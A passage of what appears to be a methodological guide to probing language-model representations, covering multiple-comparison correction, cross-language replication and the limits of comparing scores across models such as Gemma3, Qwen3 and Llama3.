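9. Test each difference on the same test sentences and over several random seeds. Comparing nine models means testing 36 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent level about two of these would look significant even if all the models were equal, so correct for the number of tests.
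10. Repeat the whole comparison in every language the claim covers, with matching rules and class sizes.

Comparisons within one model are most reliable under this protocol. Two layers of the same model usually have vectors of the same size, and they share a tokeniser and training data. The same is true of a model before and after further training. Comparing one architecture trained on different tasks, as Conneau and colleagues did, also works well if each claim concerns a single property.

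Two finished language models are harder to compare, but a large and consistent difference in their scores can still be informative. Gemma3 12B scores 6.0 to 6.6 points higher than Qwen3 1.7B in all four comparisons that Odonnat and colleagues report. This suggests that the information needed for those tasks is easier to read from Gemma's vectors, but it doesn't show that Gemma's architecture is the reason.

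Comparing raw scores across languages is not valid, and neither is ranking models by their average score across tasks, because the ranking depends on how much weight each task gets. Llama3 3B and Qwen3 8B also have no clear overall order, since which model scores higher depends on the layer.
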